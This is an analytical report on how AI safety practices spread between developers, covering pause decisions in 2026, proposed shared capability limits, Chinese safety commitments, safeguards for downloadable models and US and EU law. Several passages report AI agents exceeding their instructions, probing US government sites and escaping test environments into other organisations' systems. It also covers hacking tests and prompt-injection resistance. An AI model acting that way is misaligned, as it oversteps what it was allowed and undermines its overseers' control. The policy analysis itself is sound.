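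Anthropic widened its own exception in October 2024, before either competitor published its clause. This timing complicates the view that less careful companies led Anthropic to lower its standards. If the companies copied one another, the exception may have spread from Anthropic, the most careful of them, to its competitors and then back to Anthropic in a stronger form.

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have such clauses, and a fourth has no safety policy. Each company's safeguards have a score out of ten, and a company that uses its clause drops to one point above the weakest developer. Company C uses its clause as soon as one rival has far weaker safeguards than its own. Company B waits until two rivals do, and company A waits until three do.

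| | A | B | C | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| C responds to the outsider | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| B responds to the outsider and C | 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| A responds to all three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Neither A nor B would have lowered its safeguards because of the outsider alone. C's clause starts the decline, and each company that follows gives the next one a reason to do the same. All three still have better safeguards than the outsider, as OpenAI's clause requires, but the difference is small.

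OpenAI's other condition, that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk, might stop this, but how well it works depends on the type of danger. If anyone can already use the outsider's model to design a weapon, removing the same protection from a second model may add little risk. But each company's AI system carries a separate risk of loss of control.

Suppose a weakly protected developer has a 2% chance each year of a serious accident of this kind, and a well-protected one has a 0.5% chance. If only the outsider is weakly protected, the chance that at least one of the four has an accident is about 3.5% a year. If all four are weakly protected, it is about 7.8%. A rival's carelessness is therefore a poor reason for a company to relax its protections against losing control of its own systems.

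Anthropic's second condition for delay applies only if all competitors with highly capable models have strong safeguards, so one careless company at the frontier can cancel it. If each competitor independently has an 80% chance of meeting that standard, the chance that all of them do is 64% with two competitors but only 33% with five. The first condition would not apply in such a case either, because it requires that no competitor be close.

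If every frontier developer adopted Anthropic's clauses, they could all end up with strong safeguards, because each would have to match the others, or with weak ones, because none would have to move first. If one frontier developer did not adopt the clauses and never improved its safeguards, the rest would end up with weak ones too, unless some company did more than its policy required. A developer well behind the frontier would not have this effect, because the clauses count only competitors that have a highly capable model or soon will.

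### Pauses in the second half of 2026

In the months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the leading developers began to pause anyway.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Action |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Halted development of its models |
| Late September | OpenAI | Paused training of its latest models |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 22 November | OpenAI | Published a measure of its training progress |
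| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced a training delay and a pause in releases |
| 30 November | OpenAI | Proposed shared limits on AI capability |
| 4 December | Anthropic | Published its own figures on OpenAI's measure |

OpenAI first halted training after the disclosure of a cyberattack on the start-up Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and that OpenAI was moving resources towards safety. OpenAI halted training again hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

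A few days later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI's own failures explain these decisions better than Anthropic's example does. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories before Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described Altman's remarks on 11 September, citing Bloomberg. Amodei published his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that weekend.

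Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, both responded favourably to the essay. Karpf questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A general slowdown would help preserve Anthropic's lead, so competitors have some reason to doubt its motives even if the proposal is sincere.

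In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

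In the same essay, Amodei said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He said the company would also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

Version 3.0 did not clearly require any of this, so Anthropic's delay shows that a company can pause without having promised to. It can also end such a pause whenever it likes. The delay became public 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, called the largest on record. This is some evidence against Hermle and Leicht's prediction, cited by Gallagher, that investors would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns, though a six-week delay is a mild test.

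Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, but that describes the delay's effect on Anthropic. It may have slowed the field as a whole much less, because competitors did not have to stop. Anthropic had warned in February about delays that reduce one company's lead without slowing the others. The delay would be more useful if competitors joined in, or if the extra work on alignment produced methods that they adopted.

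### Agreeing on a limit

On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. They argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition alone should not decide how capable AI becomes. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that developers would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit.

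Developers cannot agree on a limit without a common way to measure capability. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. At 50%, its perplexity is 2, so a lower number means a better model. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

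Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements, although he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. When he referred to "shared" safety measures, he linked to Amodei's September essay. The link is unusually direct evidence that one developer's proposal influenced another's.

Anthropic responded 12 days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He thought loss was an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it ignores the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. It is also easy to manipulate, and limiting it would push developers to put more effort into that second stage.

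The first of these drawbacks could be large. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that downloadable models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best downloadable models overall, with a 95% range from 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a fixed limit would at most halve the speed of progress. An advance that would otherwise take a year would take about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would apply to those companies, especially once a limit gave them a reason to concentrate on other methods.

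By 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had matched each other's disclosures but had not agreed on a limit. OpenAI had paused training before Anthropic did, for its own reasons. It is the only competitor known to have taken comparable steps. Google, Meta and SpaceX are not known to have announced a similar delay, but only five days had passed since Amodei's essay.

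## Chinese developers and models with downloadable weights

Limits that American developers agree on will not bind their Chinese competitors, some of which are less than a year behind. Most of the leading Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify a copy. A safety practice from Anthropic or OpenAI therefore has to be adopted by companies in another country and still work on models that those companies no longer control.

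### What seventeen Chinese companies promised

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached others. Two more, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

By then, China had its own version. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to:

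1. put someone in charge of safety, set risk baselines and manage risks throughout a model's life;
2. red-team models before releasing or updating them;
3. protect training data from tampering and users' data from leaks;
4. secure the computer systems that run their models;
5. disclose their safety measures and each model's abilities, limitations and risks;
6. research the risks of newer systems, such as AI agents and robots.

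Singer concludes that the Seoul commitments directly inspired this text, since many of the promises match and some of the wording is identical. But this text omits the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for risks | Yes | Yes |
| Level of risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk | "Realistic" baselines |
| If the risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | No promise to stop |
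| Publication | A safety policy by February 2025 | Safety measures, with no deadline |
| Security of data and infrastructure | Less detailed | A separate promise for each |
| Open-source releases | No specific promise | "Appropriate" safety measures |

A company could keep all six Chinese promises and still release a model it had found to be dangerous. Singer suggests that rules about when to stop looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it would not overregulate AI. Companies are also asked to focus their tests on fields such as health care, finance and law. Unlike the White House commitments, the Chinese text does not mention biological or chemical weapons.

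The China AI Industry Alliance works under the guidance of the industry ministry, and a ministry think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), runs its secretariat. The commitments contain no penalties, but a Chinese company may take them more seriously than an American company would take a similar pledge, because a voluntary pledge in China can signal that a law is coming. In 2019 and 2020, the alliance produced recommendations and an industry pledge that, according to Singer, became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

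CnAISDA published a revised version in July 2025, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CnAISDA is a network of Chinese research institutions that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. The revision added a seventh promise, on international cooperation, and an instruction for companies to guard against misuse in "high-risk scenarios". It also removed the original's reference to "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, so it has more on misuse and less on loss of control.

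### What the companies did next

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reported that, by October 2025, none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. It also noted that DeepSeek was absent from the second round of Chinese commitments. A reader commented under the article that this was misleading, because the second round was a plan for future work, and DeepSeek and other large companies had already disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the first round.

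Such disclosures would partly fulfil the fifth promise, but they are not safety policies of the kind the Seoul signatories agreed to publish. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had still not published one. Z.ai was the only one of the three that had promised to, and it had made that promise more than two years earlier.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, did more than the companies. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published a detailed process for managing severe risks. They also published test results for Chinese and foreign models. Elmgren and colleagues write that Chinese researchers had previously paid limited attention to risks such as strategic deception and help with weapons of mass destruction. Shanghai AI Lab ran its tests with Inspect, free software from the UK's AI Security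 Institute (UK AISI). Here, as in xAI's use of Anthropic's audit tool, free testing software spread more easily than a rule about when to hold back a model.

CAICT also tests models. In July 2025, it assessed 15 models from the DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba) and GLM (Z.ai) families but kept most of the results anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Anonymous results may help a company fix its own model, but they put little pressure on a less careful company because customers cannot tell which model did badly. Responsible Care had the same weakness when only a consultant knew how much progress each member had made.

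In 2026, ByteDance set up a new safety department and Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. An earlier issue reported that thirteen Chinese companies had signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents. In May, Concordia AI reported that its own tests suggested safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

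### What outside testers found

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the safeguards of a Chinese model that was probably the most capable downloadable model when it came out in June 2026. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software, without stating a harmful purpose, it never refused. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

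GLM-5.2 did better at resisting attacks that hide instructions in what an AI agent reads. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried succeeded, and the model withstood custom-made attacks for longer than other downloadable models did. A company that buys an agent wants this protection for itself, whereas a model's refusal to help with biological weapons mostly protects people outside the company.

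Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking ability, the security of agents or safeguards. CAISI's comparison put Z.ai at a disadvantage, because CAISI ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on. The results therefore apply to people who download GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's own service may be more restrictive.

The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

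The institutes published these findings on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service. Moonshot still released the weights on 27 July. Launching a model online before releasing its weights gives outsiders a chance to find problems while the developer can still act on them.

### Whether scorecards undervalue Chinese companies

Western scorecards give a lot of weight to voluntary policies, which a company may see little need to publish if the state already regulates it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public in China, and companies whose services could influence public opinion have to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes a regulatory system that covers many stages of a model's development, from training data to launch as an online service.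 A low grade for a Chinese company may therefore partly reflect a different legal system.

The Future of Life Institute wrote that its ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflected China's rules. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got better grades than Meta and xAI for current harms, which include poor privacy and weak results on general safety tests. But all three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities. CAISI's results, which are based on how models behaved rather than what their developers published, are consistent with those failing grades.

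The most likely explanation is that Chinese rules have mainly addressed other harms. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, found that the authorities still concentrated on information security and politically sensitive content. *Digital Rights Report July 2026*, from the advocacy group HRIC, cites research showing that China's technical standards classify departures from the Communist Party's approved narratives as a security risk. Asia Society also found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as legal compliance. A company that takes this approach will do little about dangers the law doesn't cover.

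Some people at the conference said American restrictions on chip exports left Chinese developers with less computing power for safety tests. This could explain more limited testing, but a company needs almost no computing power to publish a policy.

China's regulators have paid more attention to severe risks in their guidance than in binding law. The internet regulator has relied on a standards committee that updates a non-binding safety framework each year. It did not hurry to add new rules after those of 2023, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The framework's second version, in 2025, paired specific risks with technical countermeasures and called for a national system of safety assessment (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That October, China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but AI Safety in China notes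 that it is in a chapter about what the state will do to support and promote cybersecurity.

This began to change in autumn 2026. Concordia AI reported in September that the regulator had warned about loss of control and the use of AI in biology, and that the framework had reached its third version. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026). AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) adds that the standards should address the possibility of AI escaping human control, but notes that reports of the plan gave no timetable.

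If these standards become binding, they could spread safety practices much faster than voluntary commitments have. Chinese developers already have staff and procedures for meeting official requirements, and a law would also apply to companies that made no voluntary commitments. But someone would have to check compliance, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that Chinese authority over AI is divided among many agencies. The standards would also need to cover the release of weights, because rules for online services in China have little effect on a copy running on a server in another country.

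### What changes when users can download a model

Anthropic or OpenAI can monitor how people use a model, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses these options for every copy run outside its own service, as UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains.

| Safeguard | If the developer hosts the model | If users can download it |
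|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Lasts | Lasts until a user trains the model on similar material |
| Testing before release | Developer can still fix a problem it missed | Developer cannot fix copies already downloaded |
| Training the model to refuse | Users can try to get around it | Users can often remove it |
| Filters and monitoring | Cover every user | Cover only the developer's own service |
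| Withdrawing the model | Possible | Impossible |

A company like DeepSeek could therefore copy most of a careful competitor's safeguards in good faith and still do little to reduce misuse of its model. It would have more effect if it copied how the competitor chooses training data, tests the model and decides whether to publish the weights, all of which happen before release.

UK AISI says that users with access to a model's weights can often easily reverse the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. CAISI reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2, writing that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist manipulation through prompts. CAISI's results are therefore a lower bound on what a determined user could get from the model. UK AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent downloadable models, even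 before anyone modified them.

Downloadable models also limit what careful developers can achieve by restricting access to their own models. In UK AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had about the same hacking ability as closed models that were four to seven months older. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Other tests give somewhat different figures, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro's overall capabilities about eight months behind. Restricting access to a dangerous model gives defenders time to prepare, but perhaps only until a similar model is available without restrictions.

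In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), a senior engineer at Zhipu countered that publishing the weights changed little because most people lack the computing power to run such large models at a scale that would threaten national security. That is a fair point about large campaigns, but smaller attacks cost little. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt at its simulated network attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker can rent a server or use any company that hosts the model.

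### Moonshot's filtered model

In October 2026, Moonshot removed material related to hacking from the training data of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and from the exercises it used in later training. Users cannot simply switch this precaution off. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%.

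The new model still outperformed its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the spread of hacking ability but did not stop it. Hacking skill also overlaps with programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Like Meta's threshold, this standard depends on what competitors have done. As long as American companies' closed models stay several months ahead, Moonshot could meet it while releasing a model much more dangerous than its last one. The standard also doesn't distinguish between a capability that Anthropic offers to selected organisations and one that anybody can download.

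Moonshot's reasons for acting are unclear. The Chinese commitments are an unlikely cause, because the company was not among the first signatories. The British and American tests had drawn attention to Kimi K3's weak safeguards three months earlier. The Chinese government was also becoming more concerned. A week before Moonshot's announcement, it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have begun filtering its data before that draft appeared, although it may have known that new controls were coming.

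The Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights, but it has reasons not to. Webster points out that open releases have brought Chinese companies users and prestige abroad. He adds that officials may expect American developers, who are ahead, to run into new dangers first, which would give China time to block a release. Cheung and Wang describe proposals by Chinese scholars to let companies publish basic models freely, require a security review for frontier models and keep the most sensitive ones closed. The proposals were not yet law in August 2026, but the commerce ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

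### Downloadable models from France and the United States

Not all Chinese companies publish their models' weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service before returning to open releases with Qwen 3.8. Webster thinks Alibaba probably did this for commercial reasons, since it is a large cloud provider that earns money by hosting models. Keeping a model closed is therefore not proof that a developer is cautious. Companies can also have commercial reasons to publish weights. Cheung and Wang quote a Zhipu product director who said that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's online service, so it had to publish its weights to enter that market.

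Companies outside China also publish weights. In October 2026, the French developer Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4 (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December, presenting it as an American alternative to Chinese models. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

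Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* lists Mistral and Amazon among the original Seoul signatories, but of the two, only Amazon published a safety policy. Mistral is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI laws, but the Future of Life Institute ranked it below all three Chinese companies in its index and criticised Mistral's leaders for playing down severe risks.

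Amazon's policy sets out when the company would withhold a release. This promise matters for a model like Ergo because Amazon cannot recall downloaded copies. Outsiders can compare Ergo's release with the promise, but Mistral has published nothing similar for Large 4.

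## Laws and government accords that extend voluntary practice

Mistral promised governments a safety policy but never published one. No voluntary programme could force it to, but a law can compel a company like that. In an early example, the US government took much of the chemical industry's own security code and applied it to companies that had never signed up to it.

### From the Security Code to federal rules

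After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials feared that terrorists would strike a chemical plant next. An Army study in 2002 estimated that one successful attack could endanger up to 2.4 million people, according to von Knebel. The industry's trade association added a Security Code to Responsible Care, and every member had to follow it.

Under the code, a company scored each plant on how hard it would be to attack, how much harm an attack would do and how attractive a target it was, then used the total to sort its plants into four tiers. Starting with the riskiest plants, it carried out a "security vulnerability assessment" to find weak points, dealt with them, and asked an outsider such as a fire officer or an insurance auditor to check the work.

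The federal Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which took effect in 2007, copied much of this. They used risk tiers, required the same assessments under the same name, and set out the steps in nearly the same order. But the government sent its own inspectors. It also used a list of chemicals and quantities to decide which plants to cover, so a plant could no longer avoid the rules by staying out of the trade association.

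These standards lasted 16 years. Congress had authorised them only for limited periods and let the last authorisation expire on 28 July 2023, after which inspectors could no longer enforce them. The association's members still had their Security Code, but other companies were free to do less. No one knows how much safer the code had made the plants. Von Knebel points out that all members had to follow it, so there is no comparison group within the programme.

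Laws came to cover other parts of Responsible Care too, and the share of its content they covered rose from 13% to 75% by 2000. This overlap is only weak evidence that the programme influenced the law, because lawmakers had their own reasons to act after Bhopal and would probably have introduced some of the rules anyway.

### What the AI laws require

AI laws also resemble what some companies were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including US state bills, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine include four duties for developers: to write a safety policy, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies by the time of the Seoul summit.

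CSIS describes the rules and the companies' policies as developing together, because the same few companies, researchers and campaign groups gave advice in each place. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then led one of the groups that wrote the EU code. CSIS doesn't think one government simply copied another, or that the companies dictated the text.

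The table compares the main rules for the most powerful models. The training thresholds are numbers of calculations used to train a model, and 10²⁶ is ten times 10²⁵.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the EU | Over 10²⁶ operations, from developers with revenue of at least $500 million | Same as California |
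| Safety policy | Required, but the public may see only a summary | Must publish and follow | Must publish and follow |
| Outside evaluation | Required by the code, with exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Same as California |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
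| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027. Both state laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The EU's Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from hackers, and report serious incidents, but it leaves the details to the code. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

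When the code opened for signature in summer 2025, Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it. The first list of signatories included none of the leading Chinese developers.

In at least one case, signing the code was a poor predictor of a company's conduct. Mistral accepted the whole code but still had no public safety policy a year later. It may have given the EU one privately, since signatories can publish less than they submit.

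### Who escapes

The Californian and New York laws exempt any developer with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, however dangerous its models are. This spares start-ups a lot of paperwork, but it can also exempt less careful developers that are small. The EU has no such exemption for its strictest duties and covers far more models. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, according to CSIS.

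Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to a model's capability. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of a leading developer's best models could therefore fall outside a law that its practices helped shape. The EU can address this by adding a smaller model to its list. California's lawmakers considered a similar but slower power and dropped it.

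Earlier versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluations, but lawmakers removed the requirement before the bills became law. An early version of the RAISE Act would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed too great a risk, but the final law does not. CSIS concludes that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that mirrored existing industry practice succeeded.

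The White House commitments of 2023 and the Chinese commitments of 2024 had no rule about when to hold back a model, and Anthropic and Meta weakened their own rules on this in 2026. Companies sometimes hold a model back anyway. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because of the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS observes that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have released the model.

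A state can still require more than most companies have done voluntarily. In 2026 Illinois approved SB 315, which makes outside evaluations compulsory.

### What the fines are worth

If a new model would bring its developer an extra $10 million a week in profit, each day of delay would cost about $1.4 million, more than California's largest fine for one violation. A developer that cared only about money would skip a day-long test and pay the fine, even if it was certain to get caught. It might hesitate if one release broke several rules, or if the publicity drove customers away.

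The EU's maximum fine is much larger. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026. A fine of three per cent of that would be nearly $600 million, more than a year of the extra profit in this example. The actual fine could be much smaller, but the developer would have to take the possibility seriously.

The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. It can also evaluate models itself and restrict their sale (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). By mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations'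 systems.

On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as early as that month. The outcome is uncertain, partly because some lawyers think the Act's exemption for some research covers tests like these.

If the investigations go ahead, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the more careful developers, will be among the first to face the new powers. That may be proper, since the break-ins were serious. But the two companies would face them partly because they told the public what had happened, and other companies might conclude that it is safer to say nothing. Compulsory incident reports reduce this problem only if regulators can also find the incidents that companies fail to report.

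### Laws that enforce a company's own policy

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to follow its published safety policy. But the developer writes that policy and can change it, so it can comply by promising less.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic, which had supported the law, published a separate document for complying with it, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher, whose organisation tracks changes to company policies, calls it significantly thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The law therefore did not stop Anthropic in February 2026 from dropping its promise to pause.

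A company's lawyers have good reason to want two documents, because the state can punish the company for breaking any specific promise in the legal one, and vague promises are nearly impossible to break. A law of this kind can therefore discourage the detail that made the voluntary policies useful. However, Anthropic kept its fuller policy alongside the legal one, so readers lost nothing.

Even a detailed promise can fail if the company that made it decides what it means. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable at hacking. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's own policy therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI admitted in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It said the policy's wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were meant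 only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability.

Two outside critics, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, thought the wording was clear. No independent body was responsible for settling the question before the release. California can sue a company under SB 53, but by then the public already has the model.

SB 53 does limit how a company can weaken its safety policy. A developer that makes a material change to its policy has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks from its models. A company can still lower its standards, but it can't legally do so in secret, and competitors and journalists can question its reasons. This is weaker than a minimum standard but much better than the voluntary system, in which a company could change its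 policy without explaining why.

Gallagher wants someone other than the companies to write the standards. In US financial reporting, an independent expert body writes the accounting rules under a federal regulator's supervision, and auditors check companies' accounts against them. She argues that auditing alone would not be enough in AI, because Anthropic would probably pass an audit against a document it had designed to be easy to satisfy.

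Virginia and Connecticut have enacted versions of her proposal, with laws that provide for independent organisations to verify AI systems. CSIS notes that a draft federal bill from June 2026 borrowed the idea.

According to Gallagher, Dean Ball thinks the loose wording of SB 53 may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to identify the best precautions, and a fixed rule might force companies to keep running a test that no longer measures anything useful. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical details, so the two mostly disagree about whether an independent body could keep its standards up to date better than the companies would.

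### When ignoring common practice is negligent

Courts can also hold a company to a standard it never accepted. In the United States, someone harmed by a company's carelessness can sue for negligence, and judges often look to an industry's customs and standards to decide how careful the company should have been. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that voluntary AI standards therefore already have some legal force. If most developers test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, a developer that doesn't would have to explain why to a court after an attack.

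A developer can't rely entirely on common practice as a defense. In a 1932 case, a court found the owner of a tugboat at fault for having no working radio receiver, although few tugboats had one. A receiver cost very little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

The same reasoning could apply to an AI safety test that costs $2 million and would reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. The test would prevent $10 million in expected harm, five times its cost, so a developer that skipped it could be negligent even if none of its competitors ran it. This partly answers Lenox's worry that companies could lower the standard of reasonable care by cutting back together. Doing so would weaken the evidence of what is customary, but a court could still find the custom unreasonable.

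In practice, liability faces large obstacles. A court can act only after someone has suffered harm, and the victim must show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented it. Kierans and colleagues point out that this is difficult when developers disclose so little about their work. A catastrophe could also cause far more damage than any company could pay for. Because bankruptcy limits how much a company can lose, companies have less reason to prevent the largest accidents.

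Governments can also protect companies that follow a voluntary standard from lawsuits. The US government recognised the chemical industry's Security Code as an anti-terrorism measure, which, according to von Knebel, meant that companies following it would not be liable for losses in an attack. This protection gives companies a strong reason to adopt a standard, but it benefits the public only if the standard is demanding and someone checks that companies follow it.

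Europe has done less to make developers liable. The EU abandoned a proposed AI liability directive in early 2025. Kierans and colleagues base their argument about voluntary standards on US law.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The US government has no general law requiring developers to test frontier models or publish safety policies, and has relied mostly on agreements. One set of agreements has spread the practice of letting the government's AI testing body examine models before release. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed them. CSIS reports that by June 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had too. xAI's agreement is notable because the company had done little in other areas.

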